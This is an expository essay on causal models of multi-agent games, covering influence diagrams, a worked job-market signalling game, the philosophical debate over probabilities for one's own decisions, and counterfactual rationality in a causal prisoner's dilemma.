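# Causal models of multi-agent games: how decisions, policies and randomness are represented

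## What a causal model of a game contains

A causal model of a game is a diagram of a situation in which several agents make choices that affect one another, together with the probabilities and payoffs needed for calculations. The nodes are variables, some set by nature and others by agents, and the arrows run from causes to effects.

A causal model of a game combines two older subjects, causal modelling and game theory. Causal modelling, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, studies what happens to a system when someone outside it changes part of it. Game theory studies what agents will do when each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. Many ordinary questions need both. For example, predicting how a university subsidy would affect hiring requires working out who would study because of it, and how employers would interpret a degree once they knew that more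 people were getting one.

Most parts of a causal model of a game come from causal models without agents. Games add decision variables, whose probabilities are missing until an agent supplies them.

### Networks without agents

A Bayesian network is a directed graph with no cycles in which each node is a random variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a probability distribution conditional on the values of its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any assignment of values to all the variables.

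Take a lawn. It rains on 30% of days. A sensor turns the sprinkler on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green exactly when it has had water from one source or the other. Rain ($R$) has arrows to the sprinkler ($S$) and to the grass ($G$), and the sprinkler has an arrow to the grass, so

$$\Pr(r,s,g)=\Pr(r)\,\Pr(s\mid r)\,\Pr(g\mid r,s).$$

Nothing so far makes the arrows causal. One could draw them all backwards, from grass to sprinkler and rain, recompute the tables and get exactly the same joint probabilities. A causal Bayesian network is one whose arrows also give the right answers about interventions. The basic intervention, written $do(Y=y)$, forces the variable $Y$ to the value $y$ whatever its parents are doing. In the definition that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, take over from Pearl, the forced variable has its new value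 with probability 1 and every other variable keeps its old distribution given its parents. In practice that means deleting one factor from the product. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, call the result the truncated factorisation. For a sprinkler that somebody has switched off by hand it is

$$\Pr(r,g\mid do(S=\text{off}))=\Pr(r)\,\Pr(g\mid r,\text{off}).$$

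The factor $\Pr(s\mid r)$ has gone, because the sensor no longer controls the sprinkler. (There are gentler interventions too. A "soft" one swaps the old factor for a new distribution, possibly with different parents, as when the owner rewires the sprinkler to a coin flip.)

In a structural causal model, every ordinary variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of exogenous variables, which are sources of randomness that the model does not explain. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write this as $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i,u_i)$, with $u_i$ for the exogenous part. The lawn example is nearly in this form already and needs only an exogenous weather variable that determines whether it rains. The sprinkler is on exactly when it does not rain, the grass is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on, and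 all the uncertainty is in the weather variable.

These models correspond to Pearl's three levels of question, and on the lawn the three come apart about as far as they can.

A prediction starts from an observation. For example, if we observe that the sprinkler is off, the grass is green with probability 1, because the sensor leaves the sprinkler off only when it is raining.

In an intervention, someone sets a variable directly, for example by turning the sprinkler off by hand. The sprinkler's state then gives no information about the weather, so the probability that the grass will be green is the unconditional probability of rain, 0.3.

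A counterfactual question is about a change to a case that has already happened. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the grass was green, would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? Computing the answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the evidence to update the exogenous variables (the sprinkler was on, so it was not raining). Action makes the change, which here is turning the sprinkler off. Prediction computes the outcome with the updated exogenous variables held fixed. Without rain or the sprinkler, the grass would not have been green, so the probability of green grass is 0.

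So the probability of green grass with the sprinkler off is 1, 0.3 or 0, depending on the kind of question. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not generally true. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives everyday examples. Sales records alone will not show what happens if a shop doubles its price, since customers react to the new price. A drug trial involves an intervention, but it cannot be rerun on the same patients to see how they would have fared untreated. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models (in a measure-theoretic sense), data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels, so the modeller has to add assumptions.

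The lawn example is also unusually simple because its mechanisms are deterministic, so the probability tables determine the functions. When a table contains probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, many different functions fit it, and they may imply different counterfactuals. This ambiguity causes difficulty when the table describes someone's choice.

### Adding agents

Vonk and colleagues use one scenario to show how a causal network becomes a game in two small formal steps. A state wants to deter an adversary from attacking. Its military capabilities are strong or weak, its warning is explicit or vague, and the adversary attacks or holds back. In the causal network, all three are variables with probabilities that an analyst could estimate from records. The analyst then treats the warning as the deterring state's choice and adds a variable for how well that state does. The adversary's behaviour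 is still represented by a probability, so this is a single-agent influence diagram. When the analyst also treats the attack as the adversary's choice and adds a payoff for the adversary, the result is a multi-agent influence diagram.

A multi-agent influence diagram has chance variables, decision variables and utility variables, usually drawn as circles (or ovals), rectangles and diamonds. A chance variable follows a fixed probability distribution given its parents. A decision variable belongs to one agent, who sees only the values of its parents, so the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. Each utility variable is a number belonging to one agent, who wants the sum of their utilities to be as large as possible. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduces the idea with an example in which Alice can poison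 a neighbour's tree that blocks her view, and later decides whether to build a patio. By then she knows whether the neighbour has called a tree doctor but cannot check the tree's health. The diagram therefore has an arrow to her patio decision from the tree doctor variable but not from the tree's health.

What the diagram leaves blank is how the agents choose. A decision rule fills in one blank: it gives the probability of each action at one decision for every combination of values that the agent might observe there. A policy is all of one agent's decision rules together, and a policy profile is one policy for every agent. Koller and Milch point out that a decision rule has exactly the same form as the conditional distribution of a chance variable. Once every agent has a policy, then, the decisions behave like chance variables, and what remains is an ordinary Bayesian network. With $\pi$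 for the policy profile and $pa$ for the values of a variable's parents, its joint distribution is

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x,d,u)=\prod_{V\ \text{not a decision}}\Pr(v\mid pa_V)\;\cdot\prod_{D\ \text{a decision}}\pi_D(d\mid pa_D).$$

The left-hand product is fixed by the situation. The right-hand one is up to the agents.

Agent $i$'s expected utility under $\pi$ is the expected sum of that agent's utility variables in this network:

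$$EU^i(\pi)=\sum_{U\in \mathbf{U}^i}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give that agent a higher expected utility, with the other agents' policies fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies.

An influence diagram can give the correct expected utilities even if its arrows are not causal. Suppose a doctor sees a test result and decides whether to treat. The disease causes the result, but a diagram with that arrow reversed and its probability tables recomputed gives every decision rule the same expected utility as the original. The reversed diagram gives wrong answers only about interventions. If a careless technician marked every sample positive, for example, it would imply that the number of people who are ill had changed. A causal game rules this out. Hammond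 and colleagues define it as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network under every policy profile. Their structural causal games become structural causal models under every policy profile, which requires decisions to have exogenous variables too.

With policies fixed, the $do$ operation works as it did in the lawn example. The deterrence game of Vonk and colleagues has an equilibrium in which the deterring state sends an explicit warning exactly when it is strong, and the adversary attacks exactly when the deterring state is weak. The deterring state is equally likely to be strong or weak. It gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak. An observer who sees an explicit warning can infer that the state is strong and expect it to get 1. If allies force the state to send an explicit warning regardless of its capabilities, and both policies stay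 the same, its expected payoff is 0, because half the time it is weak and the adversary attacks despite the warning.

Causal games draw on several decades of work, most of it done for other purposes. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. The usual citation is Howard and Matheson (1984), though *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also credits work by Miller and colleagues from 1976. Heckerman and Shachter later proposed a causal reading of these single-agent diagrams. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents, first in a 2001 symposium paper and then in a 2003 journal article with the same title. They were interested largely in computation, since a diagram can be exponentially smaller than the matching game tree and its structure shows which decisions can be solved separately. Causal games, as Hammond and colleagues define them, combine this work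 with Pearl's work on causal models.

### The job-market game

A small signalling game from Hammond and colleagues illustrates all of this. A worker is hard-working ($h$) or lazy ($\neg h$), each with probability 1/2, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university ($g$) or not ($\neg g$). The firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job ($j$) or not ($\neg j$). A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard one and gets 0 by rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

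| Worker | Job offered | Job refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

As a diagram, temperament ($T$) is the only chance variable. It has an arrow to the worker's decision ($D^1$), which has an arrow to the firm's decision ($D^2$). The worker's utility depends on all three variables and the firm's on temperament and hiring only. University does not make anyone more productive here. There is no arrow from $T$ to $D^2$, because the firm cannot observe temperament. Leaving out the utilities, which follow from the table, the product formula becomes

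$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(t,d^1,d^2)=\Pr(t)\;\pi_{D^1}(d^1\mid t)\;\pi_{D^2}(d^2\mid d^1).$$

The missing arrow means that the firm sees only the worker's education when it decides whether to make an offer. So under any policies, once an observer knows whether the worker went to university, learning that the firm made an offer adds nothing about the worker's temperament.

We can find the equilibria by starting with the firm. If the firm believes, after seeing the worker's education, that the worker is hard-working with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $3q-2(1-q)=5q-2$ from hiring and $-q$ from rejecting. It therefore prefers to hire when $q$ is above 1/3 and to reject when $q$ is below 1/3, and is indifferent at 1/3. With no information, $q$ is 1/2, so the firm would hire.

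Let $a$ be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and $b$ the probability that it hires a non-graduate. A hard worker's expected payoff is $5a-1$ with university and $5b$ without, so a hard worker does better by going to university when $a-b$ exceeds 1/5. A lazy worker does better by going when $a-b$ exceeds 2/5.

*Nobody studies.* Education carries no information, so the firm believes a non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2 and hires them ($b=1$). Studying is then not worthwhile for any $a$, because $a-b$ is never positive. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff and can be anything, which makes this a family of equilibria. The worker always gets a job without studying, and their expected payoff is 5.

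*Half the hard workers study.* Lazy workers never go to university, and hard workers go with probability 1/2. Every graduate is hard-working, so the firm always hires graduates ($a=1$). Non-graduates are hard-working with probability $\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/2}=\frac13$, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring them. It can therefore hire them with probability $b=4/5$, so $a-b=1/5$. A hard worker's expected payoff is 4 with or without university, so he is willing to randomise. A lazy worker would get 3 by going to university and expects 4 by not going. The worker's overall expected payoff is 4.

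*Everybody studies.* A graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2, and the firm hires all graduates ($a=1$). Lazy workers go to university only if the firm hires non-graduates with probability $b$ of at most 3/5, because they get 3 if they study and expect $5b$ if they don't. The firm never meets a non-graduate, so again any such $b$ is a best response. Hard workers get 4 and lazy ones get 3, so the worker expects 7/2 before learning which type they are.

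There are no other equilibria. If lazy workers ever study, $a-b$ is at least 2/5, so every hard worker studies and the firm hires all graduates. Any non-graduates would then be lazy and the firm would reject them, so they would rather study too, and everybody studies. If lazy workers never study, hard workers cannot all study, because the firm would again reject all non-graduates and lazy workers would do better with a degree. Hard workers must therefore either never study or randomise. They randomise only if the firm hires non-graduates with probability 4/5, which requires the firm to be indifferent about hiring them. It is indifferent only when exactly half the hard workers study.

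The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in every one of these equilibria. The worker's expected payoff is 5 when nobody studies. When half the hard workers study, it falls by 1, with 1/4 due to the cost of university and 3/4 due to lost jobs, because the firm rejects one in five non-graduates. When everybody studies, everybody is hired, and the worker's expected payoff falls by 3/2, all due to the cost of university, even though a degree then gives the firm no information.

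The equilibria in which everybody studies also depend on behaviour that never occurs. The firm must be somewhat reluctant to hire non-graduates, but because there are none, Nash equilibrium does not require this reluctance to be sensible. It would be sensible if the firm believed that any non-graduate who did appear was hard-working with probability 1/3 or less. That belief is not absurd, since lazy workers gain more by skipping university, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not require the firm to hold it.

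When a game has several equilibria, even the easiest kind of question can have more than one answer. For example, an observer who learns that the worker went to university might ask what payoff the worker should be expected to get. If half the hard workers study, the answer is 4, because a graduate is certainly hard-working. If everybody studies, it is 7/2. The equilibria in which nobody studies are excluded because they give the observation probability zero. Hammond and colleagues therefore take the answer to be the set {7/2, 4}. To get a single number, an analyst has to assume which equilibrium the players are in, or at least how likely each one is.

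## Deciding whether a decision variable has a probability

The diagram of the job-market game includes a probability of 1/2 that the worker is hard-working, but no probability that the worker goes to university. In the equilibria, the probability of going to university is 0, 1/4 or 1, and finding those numbers required solving the whole game. By convention, the decision has no distribution until the worker picks a decision rule.

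Hammond and colleagues also require the diagram to be valid for every decision rule an agent could adopt, including foolish ones. So the modeller is claiming that half of workers would be hard-working even if only the lazy ones went to university, or if everyone decided by tossing a coin. This claim would be false if lazy people looked for work only when firms hired non-graduates. The share of hard workers would then vary with the firm's hiring rule, so no single probability for temperament would be right under every policy profile, and the modeller would have to add the decision to look for work.

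The convention comes partly from causal modellers, who treat a decision as a kind of intervention, and partly from philosophers who hold that agents cannot assign probabilities to a choice while they are making it.

### Decisions as interventions

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define causes in terms of decisions. They separate acts, which a person can choose, from consequences, which the person cannot. An act and the state of the world together determine the consequence, so all the uncertainty is about the state. In one example, a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and there are four possible states: the smoker gets cancer in both cases, in neither, only after continuing, or only after quitting. The chance of cancer after continuing and after quitting can be calculated from the probabilities of these four states, without a probability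 of quitting.

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state that the decision maker thinks possible, it would come out the same whatever the act. Otherwise, the decision is a cause of it. Heckerman and Shachter prove that unresponsive variables are probabilistically independent of the decision. In the job-market game, temperament is unresponsive, since a lazy worker who goes to university is still lazy. The firm can still learn something about temperament from a degree, because the worker may follow a rule that depends on temperament. But the worker's choice of rule doesn't affect temperament, which is hard-working with probability 1/2 under every rule.

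A decision can affect several variables directly, unlike Pearl's $do$, which forces one variable and affects others only through it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of money along with the knowledge that it is stolen. The gift makes the person wealthy, but for most people it also affects their happiness directly, so it is not a pure intervention on wealth. It can still be a decision variable, provided the diagram has arrows from it to both wealth and happiness.

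Hammond and colleagues place multi-agent influence diagrams between Pearl's levels of prediction and intervention because decisions behave like interventions even when the other arrows in the diagram are not causal.

The statistician Philip Dawid arrives at the same convention from medical data. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he adds to each treatment $X$ a regime indicator $F$, which records how the treatment came about. When $F=1$ someone imposes the treatment, when $F=0$ someone withholds it, and when $F=\varnothing$ the usual process determines it. The treatment has a probability distribution in each regime, though a trivial one in the first two. The indicator has no distribution, and *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) gives it the logical status of a parameter because its value selects which joint distribution applies.

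Dawid's example is a person with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. The person compares the distribution of how long the headache will last with the aspirins to the distribution without them, and picks the option with the better distribution. A probability of taking the aspirins would add nothing to this comparison.

### Betting on one's own acts

Dawid does not need that probability. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi make a stronger claim, and Levi's slogan for it is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this claim. On the weak thesis, agents who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong thesis they give their options no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis, and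 much of it is about bets.

A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. The price divided by the payout is their betting rate, which should stay the same when the payout doubles.

Spohn noticed that bets on one's own acts do not work like this. Take a lazy worker in the equilibrium where half the hard workers study. The worker expects 4 without university and 3 with it. Somebody privately offers a bet that the worker will go, which costs 1.5 and pays 3, in the same units as the payoffs. If the worker buys the bet and enrolls, they get $3+1.5=4.5$, which beats 4. A bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 has the same odds, but enrolling would then bring only 3.5, so the worker refuses it. The worker should accept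 a bet that costs 18 and pays 20, despite its much worse odds, because enrolling would then bring 5. Whether to accept depends only on whether the net gain from winning exceeds 1. The worker therefore has no betting rate for going to university and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability of going.

Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes the worker is certain that they will enrol after buying the bet. A worker who doubts this might refuse the bet even if the gain were large, and one who is certain of it, because a rational person would enrol, has already violated the weak thesis.

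He then repairs the argument so that it doesn't require certainty. An attractive bet on university makes the worker more likely to go, so offering the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. The repaired argument seems to apply equally to a choice the worker will face next year, yet Levi accepts that people can predict their future choices. One way out is to imagine a bet that the worker forgets immediately after taking it. Such a bet could measure a probability for next year's choice without influencing it, but when the bet and the choice happen together, the worker has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore concedes that deliberating agents have no betting rates for their current options.

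He does not conclude that they have no probabilities. He thinks a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and that bets measure this badly when they change the belief. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choosing. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. Nobody would infer that he has no probability for falling asleep. This reply seems right, and it defeats the argument for anyone who does not define probabilities as betting rates.

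Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure a worker's probability $p$ of enrolling. The worker agrees to trade a bet that pays $S$ if they enrol, at a stated price $C$, without knowing whether they will buy or sell it. The agreement therefore gives them no reason to enrol or to stay away. Buying is worth $pS-C$ and selling is worth $C-pS$. A worker who wants to avoid an expected loss on either side agrees only if neither value is negative, which requires $p=C/S$. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely ignorant of which side they will take, so the method has little practical use.

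Levi's own argument, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Our lazy worker prefers to skip university. If offered a bet on skipping it, the worker would pay any price up to the full prize, then skip university and collect, so the betting rate is 1. If that is also the worker's probability, the worker is certain that they will skip university. Levi holds that an option is not available to an agent who is certain not to take it. Only the preferred option is then left, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi bars agents from assigning probabilities to their own options during deliberation.

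Rabinowicz argues that a worker who is willing to buy the bet and skip university together may not be willing to buy the bet considered by itself. Similarly, a driver may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerving. Levi replies that the worker controls both parts, so there is no room for doubt, and that someone who considers the bet by itself has stopped deliberating about the act. Levi is right about the case he describes, but the price there measures what the worker can bring about, and it is hard to see why it should also measure what the worker believes.

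The problem is clearest when options are tied. In the same equilibrium, a hard worker expects a payoff of 4 with or without university. Rabinowicz points out that, by Levi's reasoning, an agent in this position would pay the full prize for a bet on either option, which would give both a probability of 1. Levi replies that only "one or the other" gets a rate of 1 and that the tie does not determine the rate for each option separately. Neither account derives from betting rates the probability of 1/2 that the equilibrium assigns to this worker's decision.

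Hájek disputes a different step. A rational agent may be certain that it will choose well while still working out which option is best, and the worse options remain possible until it knows. Rational agents also need not be certain that they are rational.

### Whether such a probability has any use

By 2007 Levi no longer defended the claim that probabilities for one's own options are incoherent, and said he had never meant to. In his view, an agent could have such probabilities, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Spohn had argued much the same in 1977, saying that people choose the act they like best, regardless of how probable it is.

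Rabinowicz suggests some uses for an agent's probabilities for its own acts. An agent might save effort by not thinking much about options that are both unattractive and improbable. These probabilities can also make deliberation go back and forth. In the decision problem Death in Damascus, leaning towards one city is evidence that Death is waiting there, so as the probability of going to that city rises, the other looks better. Hájek adds that some theories of choice need such probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory uses the probability of a state given an act, usually defined as $P(\text{state and act})/P(\text{act})$, and Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of revisions to the probabilities of one's own acts. These examples refute the claim that no theory of choice has a use for such probabilities, but they do not show that every model of a decision needs them.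 Rabinowicz notes that even an evidential theory could take the conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them from $P(\text{act})$.

A drawback of leaving decision variables without probabilities is that variables that depend on them can end up without probabilities too. Suppose the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. If a hard worker has a probability of 0.9 of getting a job, the probability of going to university must be 1/2, since $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8=0.9$. Under the strong thesis, the worker therefore cannot have a probability of getting a job either, at least while deciding about university. Hájek counts such consequences against the thesis, while Spohn and Levi accept them.

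Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that the gap is harmless and the disagreement partly verbal. A person who is deciding is like an airport arrivals board that is refreshing. The board displays no arrival time, though the old one may still be in its memory. Similarly, the person may still have an old estimate of what they will choose. Whether that estimate counts as their current probability depends on whether a probability has to be ready to guide action.

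### The worker's choice seen by the worker and by the firm

Everyone in this dispute accepts that other people can predict the choice. The job-market game requires both standpoints, because the firm needs a probability for the worker's choice, even though the worker has no use for it.

A hard worker's comparison of $5a-1$ with $5b$ depends only on the firm's probabilities of hiring graduates ($a$) and non-graduates ($b$), and not on the probability that this worker will study. Now let $s$ be the probability that a hard worker studies and $t$ the probability that a lazy one does. When the firm meets a non-graduate, the probability that the applicant is hard-working is

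$$q=\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-t)}.$$

When $t=0$ and $s=1/2$, $q$ is 1/3 and the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting. If the firm thinks that 80% of hard workers study, $q$ falls to 1/6 and it should reject. If it thinks that 20% do, $q$ rises to 4/9 and it should hire.

The roles are reversed for the hiring decision, where the worker needs $a$ and $b$ as predictions of the firm's behavior, while the firm can choose its own rule without predicting it. Assigning no probabilities to either decision in the diagram suits both agents, because each can fill in the other's rule and then look for a best response.

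Someone outside the game can supply both. Suppose a labour economist assigns a probability of 0.5 to the equilibria in which nobody goes to university, 0.3 to the one in which half the hard workers do, and 0.2 to those in which everybody does. The economist's probability that the worker goes to university is then $0.3\times\frac14+0.2\times1=0.275$. This is a valid distribution over a decision variable, but it comes from the economist's opinion about which equilibrium the players are in, not from the game.

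Some results in game theory mix the two standpoints by giving all the players the same prior probabilities for every combination of their actions. Each player then has a probability for their own action, which the strong thesis rules out. Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, a solution in which signals can coordinate the players' choices, relies on such a prior. Rabinowicz thinks game theory could mostly survive the strong thesis, but says he does not know how to rescue results of this kind.

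### What the convention costs

The model cannot predict what the agents will do unless we assume something about how they choose. One remedy is to give each decision a default mechanism that an agent can override. Another, used in a formalism called settable systems, is to write out the procedure each agent uses to choose.

The convention also makes it harder to learn from past decisions. Suppose a ministry has records from the equilibrium in which half the hard workers study. All the graduates in the records are hard-working and have jobs, and the firm has gained 3 from each. The ministry now considers sending everyone to university. Half the graduates would then be lazy, so if the firm kept hiring every graduate, its average gain would be $\frac12\times3+\frac12\times(-2)=\frac12$. The average gain in the records is 3 because those workers knew their own temperament when they chose whether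 to study.

Dawid states the assumption that would have made the records usable. With $Y$ for the outcome, here the firm's gain, it is

$$Y\perp F\mid D^1,$$

which means that once we know whether a worker went to university, it makes no difference to the distribution of the outcome whether the worker chose to go or somebody sent them. In this example the assumption is false. It becomes true if we also hold temperament fixed, so a ministry that had recorded temperament could compare like with like. Even then it would have a problem, because no lazy worker in the records went to university. The firm's loss of 2 on a lazy graduate would have to come from somewhere else, such as the payoff table.

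*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) points out that, when there are several decisions in a row, some of Dawid's proofs need a condition on which combinations of regimes are possible. For example, if doctors choose freely at a patient's first visit, they may give some patients the second treatment straight away. An instruction to give it at the second visit then has no clear meaning for those patients. The condition always holds if the decisions follow an order in time and, whatever happened earlier, the last one can be left to the process that normally makes it.

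## Modelling agents who can follow or override a natural inclination

In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025) give every action variable a natural mechanism, a function that determines what the agent does without deliberating. Some of its inputs are hidden causes that the agent cannot observe. Like rain in the lawn example, an action therefore has a probability distribution before any agent picks a decision rule. The paper rejects the convention that a decision has no distribution until then.

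This mechanism outputs the agent's natural inclination, $X'$, and the agent then takes an action, $X$. The agent can follow the inclination, so that $X=X'$. It can also ignore the inclination and fix an action, $X=x$, which is Pearl's $do$ operation. Or it can notice the inclination and respond to it with a rule $X=h(X')$. Following and fixing are special cases of this rule. With two actions there are four possible rules: follow the inclination, do the opposite, always take one action, or always take the other.

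Maiti and colleagues match following, fixing and responding to Pearl's levels of prediction, intervention and counterfactual. Responding is counterfactual because the agent must consider, in the cases where it was about to take one action, how a different action would turn out. A causal normal form game is a structural causal model with these action variables, a reward for each agent, and a list of the rules each agent may use.

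People change their minds while thinking, so it isn't obvious which of their passing thoughts is the inclination. Maiti and colleagues use a procedure from earlier work on single decision makers that interrupts the agent just before it acts and records what it was about to do. The models also require the natural mechanism to stay the same however often the agent overrides it. That is a strong assumption about people, since someone who always does the opposite of their first impulse may stop having the impulse.

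### The causal prisoner's dilemma

Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Each prisoner's circumstances, such as the competence of their lawyer, are favourable with probability 0.4 and adverse with probability 0.6, independently of the other's. Neither prisoner can observe these circumstances. Each cell below gives prisoner 1's payoff, then prisoner 2's.

| Circumstances of 1 and 2 | Probability | Both silent | Only 2 betrays | Only 1 betrays | Both betray |
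|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse, adverse | 0.36 | −1.4, −1.4 | −14, 0 | 0, −14 | 0, 0 |
| Adverse, favourable | 0.24 | −1, −1 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 |
| Favourable, adverse | 0.24 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −8, 0 |
| Favourable, favourable | 0.16 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | | −0.98, −0.98 | −6.96, −0.48 | −0.48, −6.96 | −1.92, −1.92 |

The averages form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Betraying is better for each prisoner whether the other stays silent (−0.48 against −0.98) or betrays (−1.92 against −6.96). So both betray, although both would prefer mutual silence.

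Now add inclinations. Suppose both prisoners are good readers of their circumstances, inclined to stay silent when they are favourable and to betray when they are adverse. If both follow their inclinations, they end up in a cell worth 0 to each of them in every row of the table. Suppose instead that both are poor readers, with the opposite inclinations. Following then gives each of them

$$0.36\times(-1.4)+0.24\times(-8)\approx-2.42.$$

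An experimenter who told the prisoners what to do could not distinguish good readers from poor ones, because fixed actions produce the same averages for both kinds of reader. But poor readers can act against their inclination, and if two poor readers both do this, each gets 0. The next table gives prisoner 1's payoff when both prisoners are poor readers. Prisoner 2's payoffs follow the same pattern because the game is symmetric.

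| Prisoner 1 | 2 follows | 2 stays silent | 2 betrays | 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | −2.42 | −1.22 | −8.88 | −7.68 |
| Stays silent | −2.66 | −0.98 | −6.96 | −5.28 |
| Betrays | 0 | −0.48 | −1.92 | −2.40 |
| Does the opposite | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Doing the opposite beats following in every column, so neither prisoner should follow. Once following is eliminated, doing the opposite also beats both fixed actions, so the only equilibrium is for both to do the opposite. For good readers, the labels "follows" and "does the opposite" swap, and the only equilibrium is for both to follow.

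Maiti and colleagues also had two reinforcement-learning programs play the game as poor readers, and gave one of them a richer set of rules every 20,000 steps. Both programs started by following their inclinations and scored about −2.4. They scored −1.9 once both could choose a fixed action, and 0 once both could respond to their inclinations.

### When more options make an agent worse off

An agent can end up with a lower payoff when it has more rules to choose from. In another example from Maiti and colleagues, player 2 can follow an inclination or fix an action. If player 1 has only the same two options, then in equilibrium player 1 fixes an action, player 2 follows, and both get 0. If player 1 can also do the opposite of the inclination, that is its best choice whatever player 2 does. Player 1 then gets 2 if player 2 follows and −1 if player 2 fixes an action. Player 2 would get −2 by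 following, so it fixes an action, and both get −1.

Maiti and colleagues deal with this by adding an earlier stage. Each agent first chooses whether to consider only following, only fixed actions, both of these, or every rule. The payoffs at this stage are the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the game restricted to the lists that the agents chose. A causal Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game that remains once the agents have made an equilibrium choice of lists. One always exists, by Nash's theorem applied at each stage. (If a restricted game has several equilibria, as the job-market game does, the modeller also has to say which one supplies the payoffs.)

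In the example, player 1 gives up the option of doing the opposite, and both players get 0. This works only if player 2 can rely on player 1 not to take that option. If player 2 follows their inclination, player 1 would get 2 by doing the opposite, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Merely deciding not to think about the option is not enough, because player 1 can think about it again.

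Maiti and colleagues also prove a dominance theorem. If the choice of lists has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, no agent can get a higher payoff by switching to another list while the others keep theirs. This follows almost immediately from the definition of an equilibrium. *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, the version of the paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, claims much more broadly in its abstract that counterfactually rational strategies "dominate strategies based on standard game theory".

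A small game shows why the theorem does not support that claim if "dominate" means a higher payoff. Each of two players has a hidden coin, with one side for each of the player's two actions. If a player's action matches their own coin, that player gains 1 and the other loses 3. If it doesn't match, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. A fixed action matches half the time, so players who ignore their inclinations get 0 on average. If both are naturally inclined to match, following that inclination earns a player 1 more on average than any fixed action, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lists that allow it, follow their inclinations, and get $1-3=-2$. The conditions of the theorem hold, but both players would have been better off with standard game theory.

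### Whether an ordinary game can represent an inclination

Maiti and colleagues conclude that causal normal form games are strictly more expressive than normal form games, which are written as a table of actions and payoffs. They prove that for any normal form game, there are two causal games that both reduce to it when agents use fixed actions. In one, following inclinations gives a payoff at least as high as the Nash equilibrium does, and in the other it gives a payoff no higher than the equilibrium does.

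The proof also uses a hidden coin. It adds $M$ to the payoff of a player with two actions if the action matches the coin, and subtracts $M$ if it doesn't. Any fixed action matches half the time, so the average payoffs do not change. If the player's inclination always matches the coin, following it raises the payoff by $M$, or lowers it by $M$ if the bonus and penalty are swapped. Since $M$ can be as large as we like, the payoff from following the inclination can be arbitrarily far above or below the equilibrium payoff.

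A payoff table for fixed actions does not determine what happens when people act on instinct, and an analyst with only the table could easily miss this. But the table is a poor standard of comparison because it leaves out people's natural inclination.

An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram can include a natural inclination. Each prisoner has a chance variable for circumstances, with arrows to both prisoners' utilities and to a second chance variable, the inclination. Another arrow goes from the inclination to the prisoner's decision. A deterministic decision rule is then a function from inclinations to actions, and there are four: follow the inclination, do the opposite, always stay silent and always betray. The payoffs are the same as before. Game theorists call a game like this, in which players have private information, a Bayesian game.

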